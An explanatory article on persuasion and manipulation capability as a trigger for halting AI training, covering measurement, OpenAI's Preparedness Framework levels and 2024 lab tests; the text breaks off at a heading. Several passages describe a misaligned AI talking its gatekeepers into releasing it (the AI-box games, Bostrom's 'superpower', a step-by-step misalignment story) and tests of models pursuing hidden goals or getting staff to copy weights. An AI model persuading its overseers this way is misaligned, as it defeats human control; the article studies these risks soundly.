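# Persuasion and manipulation capability as a trigger for halting AI training

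## What a persuasion trigger is and how persuasion is measured

In discussions of AI safety, persuasion capability is an AI system's ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Some AI developers keep lists of abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and some of those lists have included persuasion. A developer with such a list usually also promises to act once a model reaches a stated level of ability. That promise is a capability trigger, and a halt to training is among the strongest actions it can require.

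Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that in election campaigns, lobbying, disinformation and scams, whoever has the most persuasive AI could prevail over rivals with a better case. They also warn that, during AI development, a model with goals its makers did not intend might win over the people whose job is to check it. But persuasion also has welcome uses. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that many people pay for coaching or weight-loss programmes because they want to be persuaded. A rule about persuasion therefore has to specify which kinds it covers.

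### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's AI companies, use "persuasion" for any influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, in theory, resist. Their example is a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. The coach uses rational persuasion if he lays out the scientific evidence on health and the client finds it convincing. Shaming the client about their body is manipulation, because it exploits a weakness instead of offering a reason the client can weigh. Inventing an alarming test result would be deception, the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief.

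A real coach may do all of this in one session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The broader sense, which covers both, fits the experiments better, because a change in someone's opinion doesn't show whether an honest argument or a trick produced it.

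Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has difficulty with ordinary cases. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone tricks nobody, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate is telling the truth, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Graphic warnings about smoking appeal to emotion and may teach a smoker nothing new, yet they do not seem obviously manipulative. Some philosophers have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will fit every case, and that manipulation is a matter of degree.

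Manipulation is harder to define for machines, because many accounts require the manipulator to intend something. An algorithm might try out different notifications and layouts and keep whichever ones get more people to vote for a certain candidate. It could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the intent requirement or deny that the algorithm manipulates. The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a middle position, defining manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons.

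El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A tester can apply this definition to a transcript without determining what the model intended. The tester still has to judge whether a given appeal to fear exploits a bias or fairly describes a frightening fact, so some of the dispute over what counts as manipulation remains.

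### The parts of a capability trigger

A trigger generally takes the form of an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes it roughly as follows: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. A fully specified trigger has four parts: an ability, a level, a test and a response.

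In the primer's worked example, the ability is advising someone on how to make a chemical or biological weapon. The level is the point at which a malicious person with that advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging one. The ideal test would give one group of novices the model and basic equipment, give a second group only the equipment, and compare how often each group succeeds. Nobody can run that test, so researchers use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more often, exam questions. If a model reaches that level, the developer's response must be to offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and to guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft. A company that can do neither should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing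 development when the warning signs appear.

A model that looks harmless in a test may succeed at persuasion when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little more or gives it extra tools. Testers therefore have to work hard to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. Tests are also approximate, so a careful developer leaves a buffer and acts when the results suggest that the model is near the trigger level.

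Responses differ most in what they stop. A deployment limit restricts who may use a model and for what, while training continues. A training halt stops further training of a model or class of models, whether or not anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained both. The company could release only models it rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop further only those it rated "high" or lower. Persuasion was then a rated category, so a "critical" score there would have stopped development. The 2025 version includes an intermediate response, calling for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of developing a model if it reaches a Critical threshold during development.

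Limits on deployment and halts to training both have recent examples, though in each case the worry was hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited deployment of its new Mythos model to a small group of technology firms so that they could test their own products against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The two main reasons were an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. The pause was partial, as smaller training runs went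 ahead while the largest planned one waited.

How to respond to a persuasive model depends on who is at risk. Limiting deployment can keep the model away from voters and fraudsters, but lab employees who talk to it are still exposed. Halting training can prevent a more persuasive model from being created, but it does not reduce the risk from models people already use.

### How a persuasion experiment works

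A persuasion trigger needs a test, and the usual one is a randomised experiment on people. The first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, used the standard design. Each participant read one of ten statements about British policy and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control conversation. The persuasive conversations typically had six exchanges and lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average second rating between the people who talked to a persuader and the control group.

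Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, stubbornness and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the conversation. They need a control group because people answer a little differently the second time for many reasons, and without a comparison they would credit those changes to the persuader.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the study measures what the conversation adds to one-sided reading. Other things being equal, that effect should be smaller than one measured against a neutral chat, so the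 two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

Suppose 400 adults rate the proposal "The town centre should be closed to cars on Sundays". Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for the proposal, and the other half chat about cooking. Both groups start with an average rating of 50. On the second rating, the chatbot's group averages 58 and the cooking group 51. The chatbot's group rose by 8 points, but the cooking group rose by 1 without hearing any argument, so the persuasive effect is 58 − 51 = 7 points.

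Another four hundred people would have given a slightly different estimate, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Suppose the second ratings in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5, and the 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 2.1 to 11.9 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but it is too wide to show whether the chatbot is a weak persuader or quite a strong one.

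The first rating helps narrow the range because people differ much more in where they start than in how far they move. If the standard deviation of individual *changes* is 15 points, the standard error falls to 1.5 and the interval around the same 7-point effect shrinks to about 4.1 to 9.9. Hackenburg and colleagues get a similar benefit by including each participant's first rating in their statistical model.

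An average rise of seven points on this scale can mean that everyone softened slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 70 points and the rest stayed put. It does not mean that 7% of people changed sides, although researchers often report such effects in "percentage points". Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many initial opponents became supporters, and in a separate experiment they measured donations of real money. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit first in principle and then with money. A rating taken straight after a conversation does not show how long the change lasts, so measuring that requires a later survey.

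### Capability, propensity and impact

An experiment in which researchers tell a model to persuade measures its capability. Propensity is whether the model tries to persuade, or uses manipulative tactics, when nobody has asked it to. Impact is whether anything changes outside the experiment.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive people or make things up. They counted the manipulative tactics in the transcripts to measure propensity, and measured changes in people's beliefs and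 behaviour, which they call efficacy. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A model that often appeals to guilt and fear may persuade hardly anyone, so a developer cannot infer one measure from the other.

Even the milder condition measures only part of propensity. The researchers had still given the model a side to argue for, so the result is evidence about which methods it chooses, and much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary chatbot would try to change a user's mind without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues count tactics anyway because they think manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning, even when it fails to change their minds.

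Impact is harder to measure. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. One reason is that experimenters pay participants to listen, whereas a campaign or a swindler has to win people's attention first, which Simon considers harder than persuading them.

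A trigger meant to prevent harm will normally be based on a capability, because a developer can test for it before release and a malicious user can tell a model to manipulate people even if it would never do so unprompted. If the concern is that a model will manipulate its own overseers, though, its propensity to do so matters just as much.

### Three senses of "superhuman persuasion"

The level in a persuasion trigger is often some version of "superhuman", which people use to mean quite different things. It may mean more persuasive than the average person. To test for that, researchers need to compare the model with ordinary people, such as the 132 online workers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to represent the British population and paid £12 an hour. The model qualifies if its average effect is larger than theirs.

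Superhuman persuasion may also mean persuading better than the best experts, which requires identifying those experts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 people to find the most persuasive, and also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The standard is still ambiguous, because a model might beat the experts' average but lose to the best of them, or beat them all only at typed argument. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places Henry Kissinger's diplomacy and Bill Clinton's face-to-face political talk at the peak of human persuasion. Linch reserves "genuinely superhuman" for systems meaningfully better than such people in several important respects.

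It may also mean the ability to get almost anyone to act against their interests. OpenAI's highest persuasion level in 2023 described content strong enough to get "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. This definition depends on how many people are persuaded, whether they act, and whether the action is bad for them, not on how the AI compares with human persuaders. Suppose that in the invented experiment about Sunday traffic, a champion debater had an effect of 4 points and the chatbot had an effect of 7. The chatbot would have beaten the champion, but its average listener would still have ended up at 58, not far from the middle of the scale.

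## How persuasion entered the lists of dangerous capabilities, up to 2023

Worry about persuasive machines grew out of a proposal for keeping an advanced AI safe. Some people who expected AI to surpass human intelligence suggested running it on sealed hardware and letting it communicate only by text with its programmers, who would release it once they thought it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thought the plan would fail even with better hardware because "Humans are not secure," and a mind far beyond ours could talk a programmer into releasing it.

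### The AI-box experiments

The usual reply to the worry that an AI could talk its way out of confinement was that a person can always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this on people who made that reply. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and the two typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. He promised $10 to Nathan Russell in March and $20 to David McFadzean in July if they kept the AI confined. Both men let him out, according to *AI-Box Experiment*, a short web history of the game. People then offered him stakes of up to $5,000 to play again. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two, and gave up in 2005.

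After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper had to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the words that released it did not count. Gatekeepers had to keep talking for the agreed time, but they could resist however they liked, including by argument, stubbornness or dropping out of character. Neither player would ever reveal what they had said to each other.

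Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read the winning argument would decide that it could never have worked on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning why it worked. He may have given good reasons, found a weakness in the player, or exploited the game itself, in which a wrong decision had little consequence for the gatekeeper. One reader, Hal Finney, suggested interviewing each gatekeeper in public beforehand to record how firmly they meant to refuse. The interviews would have provided a partial baseline, as the first rating does in a modern persuasion experiment.

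The games involved no AI, so they can only support the inference that if one clever human can do this in an evening, a much more capable machine probably could too. Three wins in five games make that inference more believable. The two losses show that a determined person can refuse, at least when the persuader is human. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

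Yudkowsky also gave the gatekeeper sole power over the release and ruled out consulting friends or a committee, though he listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant that others might try. A real laboratory doesn't have to give one person that power, so the assumption that persuading one person is enough is still a weak point in the argument.

### Social manipulation as a "superpower"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included persuasion in a list of AI abilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership. He wanted to know what an AI much cleverer than people could do if it tried to take control of the world, and he could not learn this from a general score. He wrote that even if we knew an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually achieve. He therefore named six strategically important tasks: improving its own intelligence,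 strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He said that a system that excelled enough at one of them had the corresponding "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that Bostrom meant these powers to be relative to other agents nearby. An AI surrounded by equally persuasive AIs would not have the social manipulation superpower, however easily it persuaded people.

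Bostrom used "social manipulation" to mean skill at modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and rhetoric. He gave three uses for it. A confined AI could win over its gatekeepers, as in Yudkowsky's game. An AI could also recruit human supporters to gain resources it lacked, or persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action.

Bostrom thought an early AI might be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with people, but that it would be a mistake to expect this of a mature one. Once an AI is good enough at improving AI, it can build whatever skills it lacks, including empathy and political judgement. So in his account, persuasive power could arrive late, as a product of general intelligence. He also doubted that an AI could have one superpower for long without the others, because building a machine with any of them seemed about as hard as building a fully intelligent one.

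That doubt affects how useful a persuasion trigger would be. If models become superhuman at persuasion only when they become superhuman at everything else, a separate test for it adds little, because tests of hacking or AI research would reveal the danger at about the same time. A persuasion trigger is most useful if a model can be dangerously persuasive while its other abilities are still ordinary.

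Bostrom thought the danger might begin with conversation alone. In a passage quoted in *Book Review* (2026), a blogger's rereading of Bostrom's book, he imagined people questioning an AI they could not trust. They would have to limit how many questions they asked and how much of each answer they read, because an AI with the social manipulation superpower might need very few words to make them do what it wanted. The blogger thinks this is already happening, but Bostrom was describing a more extreme case, an untrustworthy system far more persuasive than any human.

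Bostrom also considered humans using this kind of power. A country with an overwhelming technological lead might get its rivals to disarm by persuading most of their citizens with superbly designed propaganda about global unity. If the country did this to set up a fair world government, he was not sure that anyone would have a cogent moral objection. Many people would object that the citizens never had a real chance to weigh the case, which is roughly what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by good reasons.

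### The list of 2023

By 2023, language models could hold a fluent conversation, and a question that had been philosophical could now be tested in actual products. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers routinely test new models for dangerous abilities. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced models.

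"Model evaluation for extreme risks" has a table of nine dangerous capabilities, including "Persuasion & manipulation", cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. A model has the persuasion capability if it is effective at shaping people's beliefs, in conversation or elsewhere, such as in social media posts, "even towards untrue beliefs". It can promote a chosen narrative and convince people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical things. Deception is a separate entry, which covers skills such as predicting how people will react to a lie and remembering what to hide. Political strategy, the planning an actor needs to gain influence among many rivals, is also separate from persuasion, since a model might be able to write a moving speech but not to judge when to give it.

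Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. Persuasion fits most easily in the last category. Their examples of such disruption include war between states and a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse.

Shevlane and colleagues also recommended using test results to decide how training should proceed. Developers should study smaller models before a large training run and test the new model at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, developers should delay or pause the run, find out why the ability appeared, and then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. The researchers advised companies to prepare for such delays and not to promise customers or investors a release date for a given model.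 They suggested that in a mature system of governance, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

However, they named no level of persuasion ability at which any of this should happen. The one persuasion test they described was a Google DeepMind game, "Make-me-say", in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. A high score would show some ability to lead a conversation covertly, which is far less than the ability to change someone's politics or defraud them of their savings.

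### Two routes from persuasion to catastrophe

Shevlane and colleagues advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was either misused or misaligned. A model is misused when people turn it to harmful ends, and misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Persuasion plays a part in both cases, but the steps leading to harm are different and can fail at different points.

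The misuse story runs as follows.

1. A developer builds a model that persuades about as well as a skilled person, or better.
2. A propagandist, a swindler or a political campaign gets to use it, as a customer or by stealing it.
3. That user produces persuasive messages or conversations in enormous numbers and gets them in front of people.
4. Enough people change their votes, hand over money or reveal secrets.
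5. Opponents, platforms and the public fail to cancel out the effect, and the damage adds up.

A model does not have to be more persuasive than people to be dangerous, because low cost can be enough. Suppose a campaign pays staff £12 an hour to hold 15-minute conversations with voters. A million conversations would take 250,000 hours and cost £3 million. If an equally skilled model costs a penny a conversation, the campaign would spend £10,000 and would not need to recruit anyone.

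A message that costs little to produce still has no effect if nobody reads it. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT a "single player experience", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He meant that a user who generates a false story with it still has to spread that story through social media or another channel. He said the company could spot someone generating such material in bulk. He also expected people to adapt, as they had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop appeared, although he thought the adjustment would be much harder this time.

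Fraud and election interference depend on these premises to different degrees. A swindler can write to victims directly, needs only a few of them to give in, and needs the effect to last only until they pay. Someone trying to swing an election has to reach many voters and shift them more than the other side shifts them back, and the change has to last until polling day.

The misalignment story begins inside the laboratory.

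1. Training produces a model with aims of its own that conflict with what its developers want.
2. The model can plan, and it understands its situation well enough to recognise that people control something it needs.
3. It persuades one or more of those people to act for it, perhaps without their knowing whose purpose they serve.
4. Their help gives the model more freedom or resources than its developers intended.
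5. The developers do not notice, or cannot reverse the change, before serious harm follows.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might need to persuade only one pliable accomplice. The usual laboratory measure, the average effect on a few hundred survey participants, is therefore a poor guide to this risk, since an AI that fails to persuade most people could still persuade the one it needs.

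A misaligned model has to supply far more by itself, though, than a misused one, for which a human brings the motive, the plan and the mailing list. It needs unintended aims, foresight and self-knowledge, all of which Shevlane and colleagues treated as separate things to test for. Persuasion may not be necessary, since Bostrom's confined AI could also get out by hacking. The scenario also depends on a person having enough authority to make the difference, with no effective second check. Shevlane and colleagues recommended requiring two parties to authorise any change to the systems on which a model is developed and run, which would force the model to win over both, or to deceive one about what the other had approved.

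At the Senate hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also warned that chatbots might shift people's opinions without anyone intending it, in directions that depend on their training data. He cited a draft study in which writing with an opinionated language model changed users' views. By October 2025, Altman had come to worry more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the podcast Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). A system that slightly nudges a vast number of users in the same direction could have a large effect, even if it would be unimpressive in a contest against skilled debaters.

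### Altman's threshold and his forecast

Altman had told the same hearing that one of his greatest concerns was the ability of models to manipulate and persuade, and to provide "one-on-one" interactive disinformation. He wanted a new government agency to license the most capable models and to withdraw the licence from developers who broke safety standards. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him which models the law should cover. Altman answered that the easiest rule would be based on the computing power that went into a model, but that he would prefer to define capabilities. When pressed for examples, he said that a model able to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs "would be a good threshold". He also gave the example of a model that could help create novel biological agents.

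He was speaking off the cuff and had offered to send a considered answer later. His threshold specifies an ability but not a level of it, so taken literally it would cover any model that can write a decent advertisement.

In October 2023, Altman predicted in a social media post that AI would surpass humans at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* (2023) noted the following week that he did not say what those outcomes might be.

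If Altman was right, Bostrom's reason for doubting that an AI could have one superpower without the others does not hold for persuasion, and a separate persuasion test could reveal a danger that other tests would miss. But Altman gave no argument and did not define "superhuman". His forecast was fairly modest if he meant that AI would out-persuade the average person, but much harder to believe if he meant that a system that is not superhuman in general could persuade almost anyone.

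Within two days OpenAI announced a team to deal with catastrophic risks. *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023) listed "Individualized persuasion" first among the risks the team would track, followed by cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt. OpenAI's companion update for that autumn's AI safety summit in Britain presented the team's work as a response to possible misuse and treated misalignment as a separate challenge.

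The company also ran a public competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, citing radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. That figure reflects what came to mind for people who enter such competitions, not how likely the harm was. OpenAI listed nine of the winning entries, and none has persuasion as its stated subject, although one concerned finding targets for blackmail and scams. The judges scored entries partly on uniqueness, which would have counted against the most popular idea.

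On 6 December Aleksander Mądry, the head of OpenAI's new Preparedness team, told a Senate forum that individualised persuasion was one of four priority areas. In his written statement (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023), he promised thresholds that would "trigger changes to our security, development, and deployment processes". OpenAI was about to make persuasion a threshold in its internal rules, after Altman had proposed it in May as a threshold for a government licence.

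### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI published its rules, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), on 18 December 2023. They covered four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The persuasion category now included fixed texts as well as conversations. OpenAI also put tests of deception and social engineering in this category, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had listed deception separately.

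OpenAI graded a model's persuasive capability by the best human persuasion that the model could make easy to mass-produce. It reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a highly polished podcast. With a model, people could produce persuasion up to the model's own level of skill with almost no effort.

| Level | What the model's content can match or do | OpenAI's reasoning | If this is the score after safeguards |
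|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact | The company may release the model and develop it further |
| Medium | Typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | It resembles hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled staff for campaigns, marketing or scams | The company may release the model and develop it further |
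| High | The persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes | No release, but development may continue |
| Critical | Convincing almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No release and no further development, except to make the model safer |

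Researchers can come close to testing the Medium level, because they can compare the model with ordinary articles and ordinary people. The High level is much vaguer. OpenAI wanted the comparison to be empirical, but it did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent or name anyone to compare the model with. The phrase suggests a politician or campaigner who changes opinion across a country, but such people have parties, histories and television coverage behind them, and it isn't clear how much of their effect comes from their words.

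The definition does not apply at the Critical level, which OpenAI described as a "superhuman persuasive threat", because humans produce no equivalent content that the model could make cheaper.

The persuasion category also fitted awkwardly with OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe, which was hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Shevlane and colleagues had explicitly included disruption of the political order, but OpenAI did not, although the dangers it gave for High persuasion were political. A stolen election would be a disaster for a democracy, but showing that it meets OpenAI's definition would take further argument.

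OpenAI included a mock report with placeholder figures, in which a model scored Medium for persuasion before safeguards and Low after. The illustrative tests covered much of both causal stories. Some measured whether the model's articles changed political beliefs, whether its appeals raised donations, or whether its emails tricked employees into giving up their passwords. One compared a long-term digital "friend" with a real human in conversations about politics. Others measured a small-scale version of the misalignment story, whether the model could get OpenAI's own staff to run sabotaged code or try to copy the model's weights to a new location. No test was designed to show what a Critical result would look like.

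### What a High or Critical score would have done

Each model was to get two scores in each category. For the first, testers would remove the model's safeguards and try to elicit the most harmful behavior they could, using tailored prompts and versions trained specifically for the misuse being tested. For the second, they would test it with the safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had more than doubled. The rules barring release or further development were based on the second score.

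OpenAI worked through an imaginary case in which a model reaches High persuasion, making it as persuasive as the most influential person in a country. The Preparedness team reports that the newly trained model rates High before safeguards are applied, and the chair of an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. The company may then not release the model until safeguards bring it down to Medium. It must also protect the model against theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups, but development continues throughout. The company's leadership approves a plan and the board does not object. Further tests show that the safeguards hold, an outside auditor confirms this if a qualified one can be found, and the model goes on sale.

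If a model reached the Critical level before safeguards were applied, or if OpenAI forecast that it would, the company committed to having safeguards ready that lowered the score to High. Without them, it could continue work to make the model safer but not work to make it more capable. OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not begin tasks at the Critical level of risk unless explicitly told to. This requirement addresses the misalignment scenario, since no restriction on customers would prevent a model from manipulating people on its own initiative.

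OpenAI's second worked example shows how the halt would work, using hacking as the risk. The team discovers a better way of prompting and calculates that the next model will reach Critical within six months, once its training is complete. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree, and the company may not continue training that model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to High. The same rule applied to persuasion, so a persuasion score alone could stop a training run. Shevlane and colleagues had expected the worst dangers to come from several abilities in combination, but OpenAI chose the more cautious rule of acting when any single risk rose.

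The Critical level was therefore a real commitment to halt, with conditions for starting and ending the pause. It applied only to the model in question, and OpenAI could resume as soon as its safeguards worked. The company described a pause as a last resort, "but potentially necessary". The advisory group could only recommend one. The chief executive, or someone he designated, decided, and the board could reverse the decision. No government or rival company had a role, and a competitor with an equally persuasive model could have kept training.

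OpenAI's leadership could also change the rules, and in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, welcomed the document and thought it better than he had expected. But he found it very vague in several places and warned that it depended on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. He also thought the Critical thresholds seemed too high. This is a strong objection in the case of persuasion, because a model that matches a national campaigner is still far from one that can persuade almost anyone to act against their interests, and OpenAI could have kept training until it reached the second level.

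OpenAI wrote that its thresholds from Medium to Critical were "speculative" because the scientific study of catastrophic risk was new, and that it expected to refine them as research came in.

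## The first tests, 2024 to early 2025

OpenAI needed tests to show which of the levels it had written in December 2023 a model had reached. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also working on persuasion tests, and all three companies tested their models on people in 2024. OpenAI then turned to cheaper substitutes, in which readers graded arguments or a second model played the person to be persuaded.

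### Experiments on people

Google DeepMind published first, in March 2024. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Mary Phuong and colleagues tried out tests on Gemini 1.0, Google's leading models at the time. The tests covered persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (whether a model can copy itself and keep itself running) and a model's ability to reason about itself.

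To test persuasion, the researchers recruited people to chat with the models. In one test, the model tried to build a friendly rapport. In another, it posed as a helpful assistant while pursuing a hidden goal, such as getting the person to click a suspicious link or run unfamiliar code. In a third, participants received some money, and the model tried to talk them into donating it to charity. In the last, people answered factual questions while the model argued for either the right answer or a wrong one.

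The models moved people towards true answers more easily than towards false ones. This is mildly reassuring, but it is easier to argue for an answer that the facts support, so the test partly measured the strength of the evidence. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in any area but saw early warning signs. The models did best on persuasion and deception, and the researchers suggested that these abilities might emerge before the others.

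But two months later, Google DeepMind (2024) left persuasion out of the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model that reached one of these levels could pose heightened risk without safeguards. If a model came close to a level before safeguards were ready, the company might pause further deployment or development. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind therefore had no level for persuasion that could lead to a pause.

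Google DeepMind said its initial research pointed to those four domains as the most likely sources of severe risk. It also listed possible additions, including misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but persuasion was not among them. The March results do not explain the omission well, because the models had done worse at hacking and self-proliferation than at persuasion, and Google included both of those, with self-proliferation under "autonomy". More likely, the company thought persuasion would do less severe harm, or found it hard to say at what level the harm would begin.

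In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a study comparing arguments by three generations of Claude models with arguments written by people. They chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as online content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration, according to DailyAI. Each of 3,832 participants rated a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument about it, and rated it again. The researchers scored each argument by how far the rating moved.

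Among both small and large models, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. The difference in persuasiveness between arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model, and those by humans was not statistically significant. A study of this size could have missed a small difference, though, and the human writers were not professional persuaders. The trend across generations is stronger evidence, because every model was tested on the same topics with the same kind of reader.

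The choice of topics probably made persuasion look easier than it is in an election, because most voters already prefer a party, while few people hold firm views on a topic like the ethics of space exploration. Durmus and colleagues prompted the models in four different ways, and the most persuasive arguments came from a prompt that let the model make up facts. Testers who ask only for honest arguments may therefore underestimate how persuasive the model could be for someone willing to lie. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) reported the researchers' warning that persuasion can push people to act against their own interests, which is close to OpenAI's Critical level. The experiment measured only changes of opinion.

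In August, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported two experiments. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. GPT-4o could speak as well as write. In the first experiment, people read the model's articles or chatted with it about selected political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writing in three of twelve comparisons. If "beat" means only that its average effect was larger, an equally persuasive model would have won about six, so GPT-4o was probably a little less persuasive than the professionals.

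The text version of GPT-4o "marginally" reached Medium, the level for typical human persuasion, under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o rated Low on hacking, weapons and autonomy, so persuasion alone made it a medium-risk model.

In the second experiment, which tested the voice, more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate races heard a recorded clip or held a spoken conversation, then said which party they would hypothetically prefer. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by a person, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice Low. When it surveyed participants again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the clips. The debriefing, in which participants heard clips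 for the other side, did not cause the fading, because it came after the second survey.

The voice study measured the opinions of people exposed to the model, compared the model with humans, and checked whether the effect lasted. The system cards for four later OpenAI releases (o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5) contain no test that does all three. The voice study's result also became outdated, at least for text, where Hackenburg and colleagues later found AI more persuasive than expert humans.

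### ChangeMyView

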